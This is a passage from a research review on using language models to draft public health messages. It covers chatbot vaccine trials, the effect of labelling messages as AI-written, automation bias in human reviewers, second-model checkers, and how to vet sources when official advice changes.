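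The finding on vaccination is also weaker than it sounds, because forty-five days is a short time to decide, book and attend, and a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. The trial still shows that parents' stated intentions can rise by ten points or more without any visible change in what they do soon afterwards.

### Two trials with better results for AI

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* describes a larger trial, in which 7,368 Americans talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the HPV vaccine, read a CDC brochure or talked to the model about something unrelated. The trial took place in October 2025 and included people who didn't have children yet. The vaccine conversation did slightly better than the brochure for both sons and daughters, but neither difference was statistically significant. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the conversation was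 more likely to produce very large changes of more than 30 points.

In an earlier trial by Xu and colleagues, a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot did about four points better than a CDC brochure. Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents in that trial had to spend only one minute on the brochure but spent an average of twelve minutes with the chatbot.

The best result for AI comes from a trial of bowel cancer screening, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*. It is also more relevant to curation, because one group read a single fixed message instead of talking with the model. The 915 participants were US adults aged 45 to 75 who had never completed screening, or weren't sure whether they had. Each either read a message that GPT-4.1 had tailored to details such as their age and gender, talked with GPT-4.1, read a patient page from the medical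 journal JAMA, or read an unrelated short story.

The table shows how much each option raised intention in the three trials, in points out of 100, compared with the group that got no relevant message. The Pennsylvania figures are from the preprint.

| | AI conversation | Single AI message | Official or expert text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV vaccine, Pennsylvania trial | 10.3 (default), 7.1 (short replies) | – | 12.3 |
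| HPV vaccine for sons, GPT-4 Turbo trial | 9.7 | – | 8.0 |
| HPV vaccine for daughters, GPT-4 Turbo trial | 7.7 | – | 5.5 |
| Stool test for bowel cancer | 13.8 | 12.9 | 7.5 |

GPT-4.1 had a statistically significant advantage over the JAMA page for the stool test but no advantage for colonoscopy, the more invasive option. The conversation took participants three minutes longer than the single message and had no detectable advantage over it, although the trial was too small to prove that the two work equally well.

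This is evidence that a short AI-written message can work better than an expert one, but it has two limitations. The JAMA page summarised a screening recommendation for patients, while GPT-4.1's messages tried to persuade them, often by appealing to family responsibility, and rarely mentioned cost or insurance. A health department's own writers could also write something more persuasive than the JAMA page if asked. In addition, the trial measured the change in intention only straight after the message, which is when the chatbots looked best in the Pennsylvania trial.

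### The school trial in Shanghai and Anhui

Only one of these trials found a change in behaviour. In early 2024, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, studied 2,671 parents of unvaccinated girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, at ten schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province. They randomly assigned 90 classes to a chatbot and 90 to usual care, meaning whatever local promotion of the vaccine was already going on. After two weeks, the results were:

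| | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Appointment booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Either | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate, before and after | 74.3%, then 70.9% | 72.1%, then 68.1% |

That is roughly one extra vaccination or booking for every 19 parents offered the chatbot, which would be a good result for something as simple as a web link. But most of the difference was in bookings, which the parents reported themselves, while the researchers checked vaccinations against official records. Many parents wanted a version of the vaccine that was in short supply, with waits of half a year or more, so some bookings may never have led to an injection.

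The chatbot ran on GPT-4 but retrieved its answers from a database rather than relying on its training. The team built the database using only information from Chinese health authorities, and public health experts verified each item. Before the trial, six public health professionals and 20 parents tried the chatbot for two weeks, and the team revised it in response. This was source curation, because nobody read the individual replies before parents did.

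The Chinese chatbot worked when the Pennsylvania chatbots didn't, and it seems to have done so mainly by helping willing parents to act. Nearly three-quarters of the Chinese parents were willing from the start, whereas the Pennsylvania parents began with an average intention of 28 out of 100. The Chinese chatbot's database covered where to get the vaccine and how to book, and far more of its users went on to speak to a health professional. Willingness fell slightly in both Chinese groups, by about the same amount (last row of the table), which suggests that persuasion had little to do with the result.

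Coordinators also sent parents in the chatbot group a reminder with the link every four days, while the usual-care group got nothing extra. Parents typically opened the chatbot once, with a median session of just under three minutes, so the reminders may account for a good part of the effect. Reminders can be effective without AI. In an Australian trial reported in The Medical Republic's *SMS reminders boost timely vaccination in children*, children whose parents got an ordinary text message were 29 per cent more likely to have their vaccine on time.

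The comparison with usual care doesn't show whether the chatbot works better than what agencies already have. If coordinators had sent the other parents a link to an official web page every four days, the gap might have been much smaller. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that the setting mattered too, since trust in AI is more than twice as high in China as in the three countries where they worked. Most Chinese parents also had to pay for the vaccine, and a chatbot can't lower the price. *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*, a press release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, acknowledges that cost and waiting times often influence behaviour more than hesitancy does.

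A trial that measured vaccination and gave the comparison group good official material would help separate these explanations. Researchers at the University of Maryland plan an online trial comparing an HPV chatbot with a CDC pamphlet, followed by a second trial in Baltimore clinics, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence*.

### Should a message say that AI wrote it?

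Karinshak and colleagues found that readers liked GPT-3's vaccine messages less when they were labeled as AI-written. Two later experiments suggest that the label has a real but modest negative effect.

In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, 142 young adults rated 15 anti-vaping messages written by the language model Bloom and 15 tweets written by people. Half of them saw labels that correctly identified the source. Without labels, the AI messages scored 4.31 out of 5 and the human ones 4.18. With labels, the scores were 4.23 and 4.21. The labels narrowed the gap by a statistically significant amount, but the AI messages' 0.08-point drop wasn't significant by itself. In a second study, 183 adults picked their five favourites from the same 30 messages. People with moderate attitudes to AI chose about 0.5 fewer AI messages on average when they saw the labels.

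Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg tested source labels on personal health advice in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which somebody asked about cholesterol, chest pain or freezing her eggs. The adviser was labelled as a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. For the cholesterol and chest pain questions, people rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 out of 5 when it came from the human nurse, 3.13 when it came from the AI nurse and 3.21 when it came from ChatGPT.

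The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46, while accurate advice that went against them scored 3.12. The gap was wider for chest pain, where the unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. A curator with a surprising message may gain more by explaining the reason for it than by worrying about how its source is labeled.

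The label could even help with some readers. People who trusted their own judgement over doctors' tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The link was weak, and there was none for ChatGPT, but official campaigns struggle to reach these people. The link is also a reason to worry about unvetted chatbots, since the people most inclined to believe an AI nurse may be the least likely to check its advice with a human nurse.

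An agency that kept quiet about using AI would therefore probably gain little, perhaps a fraction of a point on a five-point scale. If a newspaper later revealed it, readers could start to doubt everything the agency publishes, including what its staff wrote themselves. The gain isn't worth that risk, especially for vaccines, where sceptics already suspect that officials are hiding something.

Part of the problem is that the labels in these experiments don't describe a curated message. "AI-generated" suggests that nobody checked it. "Drafted with AI and checked by the county's immunisation team" would be more accurate and might put fewer readers off, but none of the three experiments tested a label like that. Such a label may not remove the penalty entirely. Landrum and colleagues cite an experiment that included a doctor working with AI, in which people were suspicious of AI's involvement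 in medical advice.

### Where the gain is likely to be

None of the trials that measured intentions or behaviour tested a message curator. The Pennsylvania and GPT-4 Turbo chatbots wrote their own replies to each parent, and these were checked only afterwards. In the GPT-4 Turbo trial, another AI model judged 0.4 per cent of 15,559 claims medically inaccurate, or about 60 claims that people had already read. In the Pennsylvania trial, a clinician found no errors in a sample of 50 replies, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 per cent. The single message about bowel cancer screening also went straight from GPT-4.1 to the reader.

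These trials therefore bear on curation only indirectly, but their results seem fairly encouraging for it. In the Pennsylvania trial, the text with the lasting effect was fixed and officially approved, as a curator's would be. In the screening trial, a fixed message did about as well as a conversation. An agency may therefore be able to persuade people without giving up control of the wording. On present evidence, whether AI or staff write the first draft makes little consistent difference to how persuasive the result is.

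The case for AI drafts rests more on speed and cost. Tropea and colleagues recruited their whole panel in 131 minutes and paid each person $3, or $543 before any platform fees. GPT-4 supplied more than half of the texts, so a small team could write a library of reminders and learn which ones patients liked for less than many agencies would spend on a focus group. That matters most to small departments, which often have no public relations staff, as Gullison and Fu note.

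Reading level is a less certain gain. The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses the length of a text's sentences and words to estimate the US school grade needed to understand it. GPT-4.1's screening messages averaged grade 9.4, which is better than the JAMA page's 10.8 but still well above the sixth- to eighth-grade level that American health agencies usually aim for. In the fact-checking study, the models wrote less readable text than the professionals did. A curator can ask for simpler words and run the formula on the result in seconds, but she then has to check that the simpler version hasn't lost a warning.

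There is even less evidence on languages other than English. The school trial shows that a GPT-4 chatbot can be useful in Chinese when it draws on vetted Chinese sources, but none of these studies compared an AI translation of a health message with a professional one. Translation could be one of the largest benefits, because many agencies publish little or nothing in some of the languages their residents speak, so the alternative to an AI translation would be no message at all. However, a curator who speaks only English can't check those translations herself.

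## Can human reviewers catch the errors, and at what scale?

The closest test of whether human reviewers catch a model's errors comes from hospitals, where models draft replies to patients' messages and doctors check them before they are sent. In 2025 Biro and colleagues planted errors in such drafts and asked doctors to review them. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They missed false statements about as often as omissions.

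Real drafts contain errors that are just as easy to overlook. In *Generative artificial intelligence responses to patient messages in the electronic health record*, Baxter, Longhurst and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 fifty angry or unhappy messages from patients. One patient demanded a prescription for Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid from the body. The clinic's staff had replied that they would ask a doctor. GPT-3.5, told to answer as the patient's physician, wrote that it understood the frustration and would prescribe the drug. The reply is polite and grammatical, so a reviewer reading mainly for tone might well approve it.

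Reviewers do better in some other settings. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document found 50.4 per cent of omissions, and another in which radiologists found an average of 61.8 per cent of missing words in reports. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. People checking a transcript usually know what the speaker said or can listen again, whereas a doctor reading a plausible reply to a patient has to work out what it should have said.

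### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Part of the explanation is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

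Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. Since only half of their recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the difference between the averages. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger still.

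Every doctor in that trial was offered AI advice, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below the level reached without AI. Relying on a model that is usually right therefore makes sense most of the time, which is one reason people find it hard to stop.

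Not all the evidence points this way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients, some of whom were interviewed by a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessment, but couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from the notes of those who didn't. The doctors could form their own view because they had a patient in front of them, while someone checking a written reply may have little except the draft. In an earlier study quoted in MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors*, replies that doctors wrote with a model's help resembled the model's drafts in content, and the researchers suspected that doctors were adopting its assessment as well as its wording.

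How people edit also affects which errors remain. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some of the model's drafts directly, and corrected others by telling the model what to change. Instructing the model took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. A curator who asks a model to shorten a paragraph therefore needs to check the whole text again, including the sentences she had already approved.

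### Can a communication expert judge medical facts?

Most message curators are not clinicians, and non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than experts do, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. People also defer to a model more when its answer is hard to check. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the more advanced trainees had about a tenth the odds of showing automation bias that the less advanced trainees had. The sample is too small to give the exact figure much weight, but the direction of the effect is consistent with the mammogram experiment.

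Communication experts can check whether a text matches the facts they have been given, but they often can't tell whether those facts are complete or apply to everyone who will read the message. For example, a curator without a medical degree can see that a draft recommends 4,000 micrograms of folic acid when her list of approved facts says 400. She is much less likely to notice that the list doesn't mention women who need a higher dose.

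A two-person review would divide the work accordingly. Before anyone generates a draft, the clinician would approve the list of facts, including the exceptions and required warnings. The communicator would then choose a draft, simplify it and check that the audience can follow it. Finally, the clinician would compare the finished text with the list, because people often cut clauses such as "ask your doctor first if you have had an affected pregnancy" when they shorten a post. If the clinician saw only the first draft, nobody medically qualified would have checked the version that the public reads.

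None of the experiments with curated messages tested this arrangement. Two reviewers may also catch fewer errors than an agency expects. If each independently caught 30 per cent of factual errors, both would miss 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7), so together they would catch 51 per cent. But in this arrangement only one person is checking the facts. The communicator may assume that the clinician has dealt with them, and the clinician may read a polished text less suspiciously than a rough one.

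### How many errors would get through?

The number of errors that survive review depends on how many drafts there are (N), what share contain an error (p) and what share of the errors the reviewer catches (c):

errors that get through = N × p × (1 − c)

The figures below are illustrative, not measurements, and assume at most one error in each draft.

| | Drafts | Error rate | Catch rate | Errors published |
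|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, careful reviewer | 1,000 | 10% | 65% | 35 |
| Much better model, relaxed reviewer | 1,000 | 2% | 40% | 12 |
| Somewhat better model, very relaxed reviewer | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 40 |
| Weak model, reviewer about as good as the doctors in the planted-error study | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 70 |

In the second row, the reviewer has become less careful, but the public still sees far fewer errors. Even without review, only 20 errors from the much better model would reach the public, compared with 35 from the weak model with a careful reviewer. In the third row, the model makes half as many errors as the weak one, but the reviewer becomes so much less careful that more errors reach the public than with the weak model.

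Reviewers can reasonably relax up to a point. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time a missed error would lose later. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile once the chance that a draft still contains an error falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent. A reviewer who follows this rule lets through eight or nine errors per 1,000 drafts, whether the language model makes errors in 10 per cent of drafts or in 2 per cent. The better model only reduces the checking time, from about twelve minutes a draft to about four.

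On this account, a better model doesn't make the published text more accurate until the model is good enough to need no checking. The result depends on simple assumptions about how people search for errors, and heavily on how much harm a missed error does. A wrong dose in a public message could do much more harm than ten hours of work would repair, so an agency should keep checking well beyond the point in Lijo's example.

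The greater danger is that a reviewer overestimates the model. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking business briefs, so the result may not apply to people. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

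To be 95 per cent confident that a model errs in fewer than 0.85 per cent of drafts, reviewers would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors. An agency would have to repeat this check if it switched to a new model or began writing about a different disease.

### When there are too many messages to read

Review also takes up some of the time a model saves. In July 2026, Dartmouth College researchers reported that correcting errors and cutting extra details may take doctors longer than writing the replies themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). At a large New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4 per cent of the replies a model drafted, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The model drafted a reply to every message, including the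 80 per cent that nobody answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports that nearly all drafts used in real clinics needed editing and that time savings were inconsistent.

A health department can review one post that 50,000 people will read, but not a different message for each reader. DeVerna and colleagues argue that agencies which used to vet a small number of advisories could not feasibly check millions of versions adapted to different audiences, languages and circumstances. They warn that personalisation could also spread errors on this scale, such as outdated guidance that reaches millions of people without an editor or clinician seeing it.

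Human reviewers can't feasibly check every health reply from private chatbots. OpenAI counted over 230 million people a week asking health questions in January 2026. If each received one reply and a reviewer spent three minutes on it, the work would take 11.5 million hours a week, or 287,500 people working 40 hours each. With the 300 million users OpenAI reported in July, it would take 375,000 people, and most users presumably get more than one reply.

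Message curation is proposed for public messages, not private conversations. Whether reviewers can read every version depends on how much the agency personalises the messages. A folic acid message in ten languages for five audiences has 50 versions. At three minutes each, reading them all would take two and a half hours, provided the agency has reviewers for all ten languages. Adding four reading levels and references to 25 neighbourhoods makes 5,000 versions, which would take 250 hours. Most of the benefit may come from the first 50, since a reader who doesn't speak English gains more from a translation than from seeing the name of her neighbourhood.

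An agency could instead read a random sample. A sample of 100 from the 5,000 versions would almost certainly include an error that affects one version in ten. If only five versions contained a dangerous mistake, the sample would have about a one in ten chance of including any of them, and the reviewer would still have to notice it. Sampling is therefore useful for finding common errors but does little to protect the few people who receive a rare bad message.

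### Vetting the sources instead of the replies

Source curation takes much less work than reading each reply, because people vet the system's material only once. The strictest version lets the system send only text that experts have already approved.

Jennifer, a chatbot launched in March 2020 to answer questions about COVID-19, worked mostly in this way. More than 150 scientists and health professionals volunteered to build and maintain it (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2023, *Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing to Support Credible Health*). They wrote answers using sources such as the CDC and the World Health Organization, and each answer went through a two-stage verification process, the nearest real example of the two-person review described above. When someone asked a question, a machine-learning model looked for a similar one with an approved answer. Jennifer then gave that answer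 or asked a follow-up question, depending on the model's confidence in the match.

In an experiment with 77 people, Jennifer was better than a search engine at helping them find credible information, and they trusted it more. But in its first six months it answered only a little over 2,000 questions, or about 13 for each expert involved. That low number partly reflects how few people used it, since the answers could have served many more people with little extra effort. The experts also struggled to replace old answers as the science changed. For case counts, which changed daily, the team had software generate answers from official data because writing them by hand would have taken too much work.

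A system at the Charité hospital in Berlin combines vetted text with human approval. It helps three nurses who monitor kidney transplant patients from a distance. A language model helped write the message templates, clinicians and nursing staff revised and approved them, and fixed rules now decide when to suggest one. A nurse can send the suggestion, edit it or leave it unused. Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation*, analysed what happened to all 22,157 suggestions between May 2024 and March 2026:

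| | Suggestions | Sent unchanged | Edited, then sent | Not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminders | 4,949 | 90.4% | 7.5% | 2.2% |
| Reminders to send missing measurements | 14,240 | 77.6% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Messages about abnormal values | 2,968 | 16.3% | 4.1% | 79.6% |
| All | 22,157 | 72.2% | 3.7% | 24.1% |

The share of suggestions that nurses used rose from between 55 and 66 per cent in the early months to about 90 per cent. The system may have come to fit their work better, or the nurses may have begun to check less. The logs can't show which, because they record what the nurses did but not whether each message was right.

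The nurses used only a fifth of the suggestions about abnormal values, which is reassuring about their attention because it shows they didn't approve everything on the screen. Some unused suggestions expired after five days, however, so the figure doesn't show how many the nurses rejected. When they edited a suggestion of this type, they often added information the system didn't have, such as what a patient had said on the telephone, and sometimes made the advice more urgent. The system also worked from a copy of the records updated at four each morning, so a suggestion could be out of date by the time a nurse saw it.

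A system that sends only approved answers can't invent a vaccine or dose. But it also can't answer a question nobody anticipated, and it may still choose the wrong answer or send the right one to the wrong patient. Someone also has to keep every approved answer current, which becomes harder as the collection grows.

A looser form of source curation lets a model write its own replies from vetted material. This is far more flexible, but the model can still misrepresent a good document, as in the gallstone case. Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks (2024), in *Scaling the Idea of Opinion Leadership to Address Health Misinformation*, propose something like this, called "Health Communication AI". They want medical and communication experts to help train models that can talk to people with empathy and adapt to their culture and language. These models would be opinion leaders, much like trusted social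 media influencers, but would reach far more people than any human could.

Brinleigh Murphy-Reuter and Amelia Burke-Garcia describe the safeguards in more detail in *Digital Opinion Leadership in the Age of Social Media and Generative AI* (2025), a commentary published by the National Academy of Medicine that gives their views, not the academy's. The model would draw on a curated collection of peer-reviewed research so that users could trace every claim to a source. Software would verify the sources, AI agents would apply health-specific rules, and independent experts would review the outputs for accuracy and nuance.

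Together, these layers would probably catch more errors than any one alone, but the commentary reports no test of the combination. The last layer also brings back the problem of scale that source curation was meant to solve. A system that talks to "anyone, anywhere, anytime" will produce far more text than independent experts can read, so they would have to review samples or only the conversations that the software flagged. Protection would then depend largely on how well the software selected conversations for review.

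### Having a second model check the first

A second model is the obvious candidate for that job because it can read every message. Fox and colleagues, who work for the AI evaluation firm Composo, tested how well models check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the checker gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Eight versions of the checker had rates between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was a false or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

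The researchers think omissions are harder to catch because, unlike false statements, they leave nothing in the note for the checker to examine. Rewording the instructions or asking several times hardly helped. The checker improved when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9 per cent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of complete ones. It did much better than the original designs but still missed most omissions.

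The method could work better for public messages than it did for medical notes. A curator following good practice already has a list of approved facts, and a clinician has decided which of them the message must contain, so the model would only have to check whether each required fact appears. None of these studies tested this, but it is a more promising use of a second model than asking whether a message is "safe and complete".

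Checking replies to individual patients is harder. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, compared two automatic checkers with a physician's review of 100 drafts at Stanford. The physician found errors in 57 drafts, while the basic checker flagged 43. A second version, which also had access to clinicians' answers to similar messages, flagged only 36 but identified 58 per cent of the specific errors on the physician's list, compared with 29 per cent for the basic version. More than half of the errors it reported were not on the list, so staff would have spent much of their time on false alarms. The researchers deliberately included many drafts that the software had flagged, so 57 per cent is not the normal error rate.

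Several models may catch more errors than one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all deletions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would probably rise as an agency added more checkers.

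Human and automatic checks could complement each other. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and a second model catches 58 of them. If a human reviewer then caught 30 per cent of the remaining 42, about 29 would be left, compared with 70 if she had worked alone. This assumes that the errors the model misses are no harder for her to spot than the others, and that she reads as carefully after a machine has approved the text. Research on automation bias gives good reason to doubt the second assumption.

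### What if the official advice is wrong?

All of these checks compare a message with a trusted source, which in the United States has usually been the CDC. Karinshak and colleagues treated its posts as the professional standard, Chan and colleagues vetted HIV messages against its advice, and Jennifer's volunteers drew on its answers.

In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines. The page had said that studies show no link between them. The new version said that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, although no new research had overturned the large studies that found no link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, told The New York Times that he had ordered the change.

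A curator who checked drafts only against that page could have rejected an accurate message and approved a misleading one, and a second reviewer using the same page would have agreed with her. Retrieval could also have made a chatbot worse by replacing what it had learned from decades of research with the new official wording. Old training text, usually a weakness in a language model, would have offered some protection here.

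Agencies can reduce the risk by checking important facts against several sources that don't answer to the same government, such as the World Health Organization, medical societies and systematic reviews. They can also record the evidence for each approved fact, along with the institution that endorsed it. Then, when an official page changes, the curator can check whether a new study prompted the change. If none did, she has grounds to keep the old message and ask outside experts to review the change.

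A curator in a government health department may not have the authority to withhold approval, because she works for officials who can overrule her. A rule that requires her signature doesn't protect her if she refuses to sign. An independent organisation has more freedom, but it also has funders and interests. Murphy-Reuter, for instance, discloses that the non-profit she runs is developing a language model for science communication, which is close to what her commentary recommends. Publishing the approved facts and their sources would at least let outsiders see what a curator had relied on, whoever employed her.

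Experts can also disagree honestly, without political interference. Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks hope that Health Communication AI can give unbiased information on subjects without universal consensus, such as circumcision and COVID-19 boosters. On these subjects, the choice of experts who train the model may largely determine its answers. A curator can't resolve a dispute among experts by checking a draft more carefully, but she can make sure readers learn that experts disagree and what they disagree about.
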